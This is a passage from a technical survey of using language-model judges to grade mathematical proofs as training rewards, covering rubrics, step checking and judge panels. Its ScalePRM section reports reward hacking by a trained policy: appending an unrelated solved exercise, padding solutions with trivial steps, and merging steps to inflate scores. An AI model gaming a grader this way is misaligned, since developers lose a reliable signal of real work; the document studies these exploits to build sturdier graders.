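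All three have counterparts in proofs. A judge might give full credit for a bound without its proof when the checkpoint requires both, supply a missing argument from its own knowledge, or accept a theorem that resembles the one needed. Splitting compound checkpoints would help with the first error. To avoid the other two, the judge has to read what the proof actually contains.

### When the criteria themselves are the problem

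A stronger judge did not prevent rubric failures. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The criteria are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to false or unwanted content. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, but the share they satisfied of the second kind fell slightly. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether adding more penalties would fix the problem. When grading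 without the rubric, the grader was also explicitly asked about padding, which may have counted against long answers in the overall score.

Marking schemes for proofs have a similar imbalance, because their checkpoints list what a proof should contain, while their deductions can cover only the errors someone anticipated. But QED-Nano's judge prompt puts mathematical validity above the scheme, so the judge is supposed to penalize a false step even if no deduction mentions it. This makes rubric failure less inevitable in proof grading, but it also makes the grader depend on the judge's own ability to find errors, which the scheme was partly meant to replace.

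### Rewarding the reasoning behind a right answer

In short-answer mathematics, grading the reasoning has reduced some of the flaws that developers worry about in proofs. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) defines a miracle step as an unjustified leap from confused or invalid working to a correct result. The paper suggests that the model often remembers the answer. When the model was asked to answer without any working, its 64 most likely guesses included the right answer for 83% of the solutions with miracle steps and 63% of other flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

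The researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 problems. The first earned a reward for a correct final answer. For the second, a small reward model scored the whole solution from 0 to 10, using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. The criteria required explicit links between steps and allowed any valid method. The table shows how often different flaws appeared in solutions with correct answers.

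| Flaw | Reward for the answer | Reward for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions left unchecked, such as a possible division by zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row probably rose because the policy wrote longer solutions with more side calculations, and so had more chances to make a harmless slip. In a proof, some of those slips would lose points.

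The researchers also sampled 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The share of problems where at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded as sound rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the reasoning reward. The share with at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, also rose from about 58% to 84%, so the policy was solving more problems as well as explaining them better.

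Gemini wrote the criteria, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and checked the final solutions, so it could have missed the same kinds of errors in all three roles. Human annotators found little sign of this. Gemini had passed only 9 of the 304 solutions they considered unsound, and 8 of those 9 came from the model trained on answers alone. The reward model was less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 had flawed reasoning. The policy trained against this fixed reward model for only 200 steps, which may have been too few to learn to exploit it.

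The experiment compares grading the reasoning with grading the answer. It doesn't compare partial credit with a pass/fail verdict on the reasoning, so it is good evidence for reading the whole solution and weaker evidence for giving points to incomplete ones.

### When partial credit is worth the risk

Partial credit gives a judge more chances to make a mistake that affects training. Suppose a scheme has five checkpoints, and the judge wrongly credits an unproved checkpoint 5% of the time, independently of the others. A worthless attempt then has a 23% chance of earning at least one point. In a group of 16 worthless attempts, the chance that at least one earns a point is 98%, and GRPO will reinforce whichever attempts score highest. Under a pass/fail reward, a worthless attempt earns credit only if the judge accepts it as a complete proof, which is a much larger mistake.

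The same few types of failure kept recurring in medicine and science, so a policy can learn to partly meet criteria in the ways its judge tends to accept. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would favour different features each time and mostly cancel out.

Partial credit is therefore easiest to justify when a weak policy almost never completes a proof, provided that the points go to results the judge can check. Once the policy completes proofs regularly, pass/fail rewards produce enough signal and partial credit is less useful. Points that are easy to earn are not worth awarding at any stage. *Physics-R1* (2026) tried a five-component reward on olympiad physics and found that some of the credit went to formatting that a model could produce without solving the problem. The paper recommends a simple reward for correctness.

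A developer could also start with generous partial credit and grade more strictly as the policy improves. Qu and colleagues suggest gradually tightening the penalties in their marking schemes, but they did not try this for QED-Nano.

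## Does checking a proof step by step close the gaps?

A judge that reads a whole proof and returns one score can overlook a missing argument when everything around it looks sound. Step-by-step checking makes the judge decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. This helps strong judges find errors and tends to reduce false acceptances, but it leads them to reject more correct proofs. If the reward depends on how many steps pass, the policy can also raise its score by splitting the same proof into steps differently.

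### What it takes to name the first error

In the usual task, first-error localization, the judge gets a problem and a proof with numbered steps, and must either call the proof correct or name the first step at which the proof stops being valid. *FaithSieve* (2026) measures binary accuracy, which is how often the judge tells valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy, which also requires the right step number.

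Exact accuracy is harder to get by luck. A judge that rejects everything is right about every wrong proof, but if it picks a step at random from a ten-step proof, it names the faulty one only 10% of the time. Asking the judge for a reason makes guessing harder still, and lets a person or a second judge check the objection without rereading the whole proof.

Many correct rejections are poorly explained. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, in which experts had already marked the errors. Scored on their verdicts alone, the models rejected 57% of the wrong proofs on average. The researchers then scored the explanations too, giving a rejection full credit if the judge found every error that mattered and half credit if it missed the main one. The average fell by 12.3 points. Because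 a badly explained rejection kept half its credit, at least two in five of the rejections must have had an incomplete or wrong explanation.

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs but scored only 55.1 when its explanations also counted. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% and scored 35.0, so it missed most of the errors but was usually right about the ones it reported.

However, naming a faulty step only makes rejections easier to check. A judge that accepts a proof gives no objection to examine, and false acceptances are the more dangerous mistake in training. To guard against them, a judge also has to show why the steps it accepts are valid.

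### How to cut a proof into steps

The simplest way to divide a proof into steps is to have the writer mark them. Kong and colleagues told their proof-writing models to put each step between a pair of tags. That is fine for a test, but in training it would let the policy decide what counts as a step. The grader can divide the proof instead, as a judge model did in an experiment in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, the NVIDIA study.

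*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model rewrite the proof as self-contained modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The judge checks one module at a time, assuming the earlier results used in that module are correct, and another model call decides which reported problems are serious.

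One of their examples, a flawed proof for a 2024 IMO problem, shows why this can help. An early lemma proves that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma cites the early one as if it had proved that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The mismatch is easy to miss in a long proof, where the two statements may be far apart, but the module puts them side by side.

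With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and eight runs combined, the modular method and an ordinary judge each found about 90% of the wrong steps in a set of competition proofs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On research papers with known mistakes, which are much longer than the competition proofs, it found more of the errors than the ordinary judge. The main risk is that the rewriting model will repair a gap or introduce a new one. The rewriting layer in M3's grader has the same risk. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional loop that compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects discrepancies.

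### Fatal and recoverable errors

The first error in a proof isn't always the one that matters, so the experts who labelled AdvancedMathBench kept reading after minor slips and classified errors as fatal or recoverable. A fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence, breaks the overall argument. A recoverable error is a local problem that a small correction would fix, such as a notation slip or a short missing justification.

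One of the proofs is meant to show that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, but this is recoverable because the rest of the proof relies only on the curvature being constant, which is true under either convention. The error in step 9 is fatal. That step concludes that the circle must be the minimum because it is the only curve that passes a certain test, but the test only shows what a shortest curve must look like if one exists, and the proof never shows that one does. A label that marks only the first error would flag step 5 and omit step 9.

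The distinction also matters for false rejections. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of them to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real mistake. A grader that checks whether an error is fatal could avoid some of these rejections. However, AdvancedMathBench's scoring counts a proof as incorrect even if its only errors are recoverable, so a developer who uses these labels for a reward would still have to decide how much to penalize minor slips.

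### What Hard2Verify measured

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of step checking on competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, about four fifths of them open-ended. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 incorrect. Under their strict standard, a step was wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was sound, and a claim got no credit if the result behind it lacked proper justification.

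Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution was correct, and naming the first error. The scores below are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct items the judge recognizes and the share of incorrect ones it catches. A judge has to do well on both to score high, so one that accepts every correct step but catches only 10% of the wrong ones gets 18 out of 100.

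| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak judges failed by marking nearly every step correct. The strict labels probably explain part of the gap between the first and last columns, because a judge that detects an error late can still give many of the later steps the right label.

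GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that supplied QED-Nano's reward, did well on whole solutions but badly at finding the first error. Its score for finding the first error rose from 45.3 to 57.8 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. The same method raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7. Labelling each step may make a judge check it more closely. But some weaker judges got worse, so developers should test both methods on the judge they plan to use.

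Pandit and colleagues also looked at where Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, disagreed with the annotators, and found that it often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro had made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it at only one point. Seed-OSS-36B accepted that step even though it had to judge it specifically, so step-by-step checking doesn't help if the judge accepts unproved claims.

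Newer models don't seem to have improved much on this test. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the original prompt and reported a score of 85.3 for labelling every step, slightly below GPT-5's 85.8. Disagreements over how much detail a proof needs may limit how high any judge can score. On AdvancedMathBench, which has harder mathematics, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 wrong proofs. Of these, 99 had faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, which step checking is supposed to find. The newest frontier models may do better, but none of these tests includes them.

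### A verifier that has to rebuild each step

A judge can call a step correct without working through it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a verifier that must write out each step in more detail before accepting it. The verifier must keep the original line of argument and list what the step takes from the proof, what it takes from outside sources and what is routine.

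Every step starts as open. The verifier marks it as verified only if the expanded argument is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem used outside its conditions. A step the verifier can't complete stays open, and the verifier can split it into smaller ones.

A step marked as flawed then goes through a confirmation phase, in which the verifier checks whether the problem is a mathematical error or a quibble about wording. If it is a quibble, the step becomes open again. The verifier accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

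Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs from the public FirstProof challenge, using OpenAI's Codex 5.4. Rejecting an invalid proof counted as a success only if the verifier also identified a faulty step. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
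| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, full verifier | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full verifier accepted none of the ten wrong proofs, as one would want from a grader used as a reward. But with only ten proofs, a verifier that accepts 26% of wrong proofs would still reject them all about 5% of the time. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking gave the same total number of correct verdicts, because the elaborate rules led to one more correct rejection and one more false rejection.

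The three false rejections came from conventions that the proofs didn't state. One proof needed a group to be linear, which specialists take for granted. The other two inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, which an expert would assume were positive but which could be zero under the stated conditions. The verifier's objections were reasonable, but a policy that lost reward for such omissions would learn to spell out things that no specialist needs.

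A much simpler method did better on the same proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when prompted to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included material about these public problems. That is possible, but such material could also have helped the other models in the table, even though Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure. Either way, the test doesn't show that the full verifier is better than a good prompt. The verifier would probably also be too slow to grade thousands of proofs per training step, since it searches the literature and repeatedly returns to unresolved steps.

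### Why whole-proof judging did better in NVIDIA's test

The NVIDIA study found that checking steps separately made its judge worse overall. GPT-OSS-120B first divided each proof into steps, then judged each step in turn, with that step highlighted in the full proof. The judge accepted a proof only if every step passed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
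| Whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Step by step | 89.4% | 36.4% | 85.1% |

According to the study, the problem is the rule that every step must pass, because small error rates compound over a long proof. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, a correct 20-step proof has only a 36% chance of passing.

These results are less discouraging if the judge is used as a reward. They imply that checking step by step cut the false-acceptance rate from about 8% to 1% and raised the false-rejection rate from 21% to 64%. If 5% of a policy's attempts on hard problems are correct, about two thirds of the proofs that the whole-proof judge accepts would be wrong at these rates, compared with two fifths for the step-by-step judge. This improvement could reasonably justify many more false rejections, as long as enough correct proofs are still accepted for the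 policy to learn from.

But the step-by-step judge may have been stricter rather than better at finding errors. When the same model read whole proofs with a more demanding prompt, its precision was 95% and its recall 26%. That prompt also asked the model to log every step, but in a single reading. A developer can therefore get a similar tradeoff without making a separate call for each step.

### How a policy exploited step rewards

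The evidence so far comes from fixed collections of proofs. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained policies against step-checking judges, but on short-answer problems, not proofs. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, put each step between tags. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, labelled every step and then gave a final verdict, without seeing the correct answer. Three different exploits appeared, depending on how the team turned the judge's output into a reward.

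The first was to append a problem that the policy could already solve. In these runs, only the final verdict counted and the team set no rules for response format. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204. The policy worked out the walker's original speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, and gave that as its answer. It then wrote out and solved an unrelated exercise about multiplying a matrix by −1/2. The judge gave the response the full reward of 1.0.

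With judges that checked every proof step, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A judge trained to give only a verdict lasted until about training step 400. Checking the proof steps did not prevent the exploit, because the steps in the appended exercise were correct but had nothing to do with the question.

The second exploit was to split the work into many trivial steps. In this version, part of the reward depended on the share of steps that the judge marked correct:

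$$\text{reward} = 0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$$

where the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. Take a failed solution with one bad step. If it has 5 steps, the reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy pads it to 50 steps and changes nothing else, the reward is 0.4 × 49/50 = 0.392.

Because GRPO magnifies small differences, one padded attempt among seven unpadded failures would get the same advantage as a lone correct solution.

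Padding also spread to correct solutions. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it used 39, including one stating that 17 in base b "represents a number in base b" and another stating the same of 97. One of the 39 steps is false because it lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, though a later step rules that case out. If the judge had detected the error, it would have lowered the policy's score by about 0.01.

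Padding also appeared under a more careful design called Selective Advantage. This method sets the advantage from the final verdict, but reinforces only the steps labeled correct in an accepted solution and penalizes only the steps labeled incorrect in a rejected one. The aim is to avoid punishing good work in a failed attempt. But the judge found few errors in very long solutions, so when one was rejected, almost none of its steps were penalized.

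In the third exploit, the policy began to put its whole solution between a single pair of tags, which made it count as one step. This happened under another design, which gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while the only step in a one-step solution earned 1. The judge still treated the text as several steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

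### What the repairs achieved

A format rule stopped the appended problems. A response got zero unless it contained exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer. To remove the incentive to split or merge steps, the team rewarded only the final verdict, so the number of steps no longer affected the reward. The judge still examined each step before giving its verdict.

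With both repairs, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests. It had scored 34.5% before reinforcement learning, and a policy rewarded for matching the known answers scored 43.9%. Since these tests compare final answers with the correct ones, the gains can't come from exploiting the judge.

Having the judge write a reason for each step also seems to have helped. On three of the tests, the policy scored 41.1% when trained with such a judge, 34.0% with a judge that only labelled the steps, and 33.5% with one that gave only a verdict. The full results suggest a smaller advantage over step labels alone, about three points when the policy gets one attempt per problem.

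Selective Advantage did slightly better still, with 44.0% on the same three tests. That difference is not very reliable, because two of the tests have only 30 questions each. The design also needs a penalty on the number of steps to prevent padding, but Rahman and colleagues give neither its formula nor a measurement of its effect.

The format rule would be less useful for proofs, which often have no final answer to box. A proof-writing policy could prove an irrelevant lemma in the middle of its argument, with every step correct. The judge therefore has to check both that each step is correct and that the steps lead to the statement in the problem.

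### Which step checks belong in the reward

The safest option is to let the judge check every step but reward only its verdict on the whole proof. The grader should divide the proof into steps itself or ignore the policy's step markers, so that the policy can't gain reward by rearranging them. The policy may still learn to leave out steps that a reader needs, because a shorter proof has fewer chances to fail if every step must pass. The judge must therefore treat a missing step as an error. Rechecking each objection, as in Sun's confirmation phase, could limit false rejections.

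Developers should avoid rewarding the share of correct steps or rewarding each one separately. Rewarding the share of steps before the first error would be no better. If the first error is in step 3 of 5, that share is 40%, but adding 45 trivial steps at the start raises it to 94%. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gives credit for the steps before the first error, but there Lean confirms that each of them is valid, which a language-model judge can't guarantee.

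Step labels are a better basis for rewarding the judge. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs and compared its explanations with the experts' notes. The table gives error rates on 94 proofs they kept out of training.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and explanation | 27.9% | 33.9% |

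Rewarding explanations improved the results by only a few proofs, but both error rates fell. The finished grader also requires eight separate acceptances. The explanation reward is harder to exploit because the judge has to match errors that experts have already found. Expert labels are expensive, which is one reason *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its step labels from formal proofs instead.

Developers can also use the location of the first error for diagnosis, where it can't distort training. It can show whether a policy's proofs tend to fail at the main idea or in routine algebra, and where an expert auditor should start reading. The average number of steps is also worth recording. It rose steadily while Rahman and colleagues' policies were padding their solutions and dropped to one when they were merging steps, so it would have revealed both exploits without anyone checking the mathematics.

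## Are several judges harder to fool than one?

A judge that checks every step can still accept a claim that the proof never justifies, but another judge might object to it. Adding judges usually reduces false acceptances, provided the grader gives enough weight to a single objection. But judges tend to miss the same errors, so the reduction is much smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

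### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three judges give a proof 7, 6 and 1 out of 7, and a score of at least 6 counts as an acceptance. A grader can combine these verdicts in several ways:

- Averaging gives the proof the mean score, 4.7.
- A majority vote accepts the proof, because two of the three judges accept it.
- A threshold vote accepts the proof if at least a set number of judges do. This proof passes if the threshold is two and fails if it is three.
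- Pessimistic aggregation takes the lowest score, 1. If the judges return only verdicts, it rejects the proof when any of them rejects it.

### What independent judges would achieve

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong proofs and reject 10% of right ones, and a proof passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, a wrong proof passes with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. A right proof passes with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the grader rejects 27.1% of right proofs.

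| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The majority vote improves both rates, but false acceptances matter more on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. If 5% of a policy's proofs are right, 81% of the proofs that a single judge accepts are wrong, compared with 67% for a majority vote and 17% when all three judges must accept.

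If the judges always make the same mistakes, they always return the same verdict, and every rule gives 20% and 10% again.

Real judges fall somewhere in between, so a panel protects against exploits that work on some of its judges but not against those that work on all of them. Suppose 10% of wrong proofs fool every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest, so that each judge still accepts 20% of all wrong proofs. Requiring three acceptances lowers the false-acceptance rate only to 10.1%, and even a hundred judges couldn't bring it below 10%. In training, the policy may also learn to write more of the proofs that fool every judge.

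### Why judges make the same mistakes

Repeated calls to one model with one prompt differ only because the model samples its words at random. They can catch an error the model detects some of the time, but not one it never detects. A different prompt can direct the judge to check something it would otherwise skip, such as the conditions of a theorem. A model from another company may miss different errors, although companies train on much of the same text.

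A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is far from proof grading. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and with that correlation no panel could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

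In Kohli's tests, the panel's majority vote never clearly beat the best single judge, and on one dataset it scored 77.7% while that judge scored 84.2%. But Kohli identified the best judge from the results of the same test, and different models were best on different datasets, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might pick the wrong one. Some of the errors the judges shared may also have been reasonable disagreements with the human annotators, because an answer counted as correct if most of the 100 annotators chose it.

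*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, three judges would be worth about 1.5 votes at the higher correlation and 1.8 at the lower one, so mixing families helps only a little. The full panel was worth only about 2.6 votes, yet it beat each individual judge.

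### Rejecting a proof after any objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three methods that reject a proof if any check finds a serious flaw:

- In the simple method, the judge reads the whole proof several times.
- In the vertical method, the grader cuts the proof into short chunks. The judge checks each chunk in a separate call, with the full proof as context.
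- In the progressive method, the judge reads the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter. The grader stops when a round finds an error, so it spends little on obviously wrong proofs.

The table shows balanced F1 out of 100, the same measure as in Hard2Verify, on 300 competition proofs that experts had scored.

| Method | GPT-5 mini, score | GPT-5 mini, cost per proof | Qwen3 30B, score | Qwen3 30B, cost per proof |
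|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 78 | $0.0060 | 52 | $0.0013 |
| Simple, 12 readings | 87 | $0.0714 | 77 | $0.0175 |
| Progressive, up to 7 checks | 85 | $0.0143 | 79 | $0.0049 |

The progressive method achieved about the same scores as 12 full readings at less than a third of the cost. For a training step with 2,048 proofs, GPT-5 mini would cost about $12 with one reading, $29 with the progressive method and $146 with 12 readings.

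A majority vote barely improved the results, however many readings it used. To see why, suppose a judge notices a certain error in 30% of its readings. With 11 readings, a majority vote rejects the proof only about 8% of the time, while a rule that needs just one objection rejects it 98% of the time. But the one-objection rule also increases false alarms. If the judge wrongly objects to a correct proof in 5% of its readings, the rule rejects that proof 43% of the time with 11 readings.

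On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, the progressive method cut GPT-5 mini's false-acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false-rejection rate from 8% to 15%. The judge can see an error in one place up to three times: in the whole proof, in a half and in a quarter. If it missed 34% of errors each time, independently of the other times, only about 4% of wrong proofs would pass. The actual rate of 18% suggests the judge often misses the same error repeatedly. Some of these acceptances may not be real mistakes, because the judge was told to accept proofs with only minor errors, while every proof that scored below 7 counted as wrong in the test.

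Some of the apparent false rejections were correct too. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that experts had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had a critical error the experts had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objection was baseless in only two. For Qwen3 30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The pessimistic rule suits a strong judge better than a weak one, because a weak judge raises more baseless objections and each one counts as a veto.

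The team also used these methods to guide revisions of proofs for the 2025 IMO. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 full readings and 22 with the progressive method. Four of the five points between the last two scores came from one problem, so this is weak evidence that the progressive method is better. Huang and colleagues suggest using pessimistic verification in training but did not test this.

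### Twelve calls with eight prompts

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that smaller open models did worse than frontier models mainly because they accepted more wrong proofs. Their false-acceptance rates were 13 percentage points higher on average, while their false-rejection rates were only about one point higher. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it made up a justification that the proof lacked.

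The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would prevent these failures. It found 12 that together let GPT-OSS-120B identify 137 of 140 errors. With the strictest prompt alone, the model identified only 108. One prompt used the model's habit of filling gaps as a test, telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needed repairs.

Some of these prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs, so they were too strict for each to have a veto. A further search produced a more balanced grader that makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. The specialized prompts cover issues including the conditions of theorems, missing cases and whether the proof establishes the right statement. The grader accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it.

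This threshold gives the general prompt a lot of influence. A proof fails if all five general calls reject it, because the other seven calls are too few to reach the threshold. If all five accept it, the proof needs only three more acceptances from those seven, so an error that only the theorem prompt catches will be outvoted.

On the ProofBench proofs, the 12 calls raised Qwen3.5 35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The grader also became more consistent, giving the same verdict in three separate runs on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%.

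But two graders with equal balanced accuracy can differ in how safe they are as rewards. On another benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls accepted 14% of wrong proofs, while GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort accepted 5%. The smaller model's error rate may be understated, because the researchers had tuned its prompts on 200 proofs from that benchmark.

Naik and colleagues also tested whether using different prompts mattered, or only the number of calls. Using the best single prompt 12 times was less accurate and less consistent than using different prompts, even though they picked the best threshold for it afterwards. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The judge seems to benefit from focusing on one kind of error at a time.

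### Eight passes by a trained judge

The grader for AdvancedMathBench accepts a proof only if the same trained judge accepts it in each of eight separate passes. Kong and colleagues measured the effect of this rule on the 94 proofs they had kept out of training.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, without the rule | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained judge, eight passes must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% |

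The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates both changed only modestly, which means the passes usually agreed. If the passes had been independent, the false-acceptance rate would have fallen almost to zero and the false-rejection rate would have risen to about 81%. The agreement limited the rule's benefit but also kept most correct proofs from being rejected.

Training the judge reduced false acceptances more than the voting rule did. Training lowered the false-acceptance rate from 48.4% to 23.0%, and the eight passes then lowered it by another 8 points. A developer who has labelled proofs may therefore gain more from improving the judge than from calling it more often, though the two can be combined.

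### Why averaging did not beat NVIDIA's best judge

NVIDIA's *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tried averaging the scores of different models to choose the best of eight proofs for each of 60 problems. The average did no better than the best single judge, except for one combination that included an 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar proofs, which may have caught different errors from the others. More judgments from the same model helped, but the gains levelled off at around 32 per proof.

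These results are consistent with the studies in which extra judges helped, because the effect of a lone objection depends on how the scores are combined. If one judge finds a fatal error and three others miss it, the average is still 0.75 out of 1, whereas under the pessimistic rule the one objection decides the outcome. The NVIDIA team also noticed in its own data that the judge often found the mistake in at least one of its sampled judgments.

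The tasks also differ. A grader choosing among eight proofs only has to rank a good one first, and adding weaker judges can make a strong judge's ranking worse. A grader supplying a reward must decide whether each proof is good enough, and it may have to reject all eight. A weak judge that approves almost everything does little harm under the pessimistic rule because it rarely vetoes a proof, but in an average it dilutes the stronger judges' scores. Naik and colleagues also built their panel differently, by giving one model several prompts and counting its verdicts, whereas the NVIDIA team averaged the scores of different models.

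### Checking objections before they count

A grader can also check whether an objection is sound before acting on it. The NVIDIA team had a model compare several of its own judgments of a proof and select the best one. Based on the figures for the MathArena set, this seems to have removed about a third of GPT-OSS-120B's false acceptances but raised its false-rejection rate from about 1% to 9%.

Shao and colleagues used a similar safeguard to label new proofs for training DeepSeek's verifier. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and further calls checked whether the problems it reported were real. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it only if these checks confirmed enough of the analyses with that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases went to human experts or were left out. This keeps the main advantage of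 the pessimistic rule, that a minority of judges can fail a proof, but makes a baseless objection less likely to fail one.

### Why a failed call is not a rejection

A judge sometimes returns no verdict, for example because the connection fails or the answer is in the wrong format. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, describe a system in which missing verdicts made acceptance almost impossible. Their agents searched for proofs about an open problem in error-correcting codes. A proof counted as successful only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it.

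Twelve attempts reached the judges, who approved none of them unanimously. But 10 of the 36 reviews were technical failures, all from the Claude judge. In eight, the software found no readable verdict, and in two the connection to the model returned an error. The system stored all ten as rejections, so 10 of the 12 attempts would have failed even with a correct proof. The runs finished normally and gave the operators no warning.

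Treating an error as a rejection is sensible on its own, because a technical fault should not let an unchecked proof through. Requiring the judges to be unanimous is also a reasonable precaution. But together, the two rules let one faulty connection block every proof.

The panel seemed useful when it worked. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to solve the open problem, and GPT rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only judge, the system would have announced a solution each time. No expert checked the attempts, and Xu and colleagues note that a second reading by the same model might also have blocked them.

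Even occasional failed calls add up in training. If 3% of calls fail and the grader rejects a proof whenever any call fails, a correct proof loses its reward 9% of the time with three judges and 22% of the time with eight, even if the judges make no mistakes. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, but a failed call makes the grader reject one of them. Under GRPO, that proof's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so training makes a correct proof less likely. If long proofs cause more failures, the policy may also learn to avoid long arguments.

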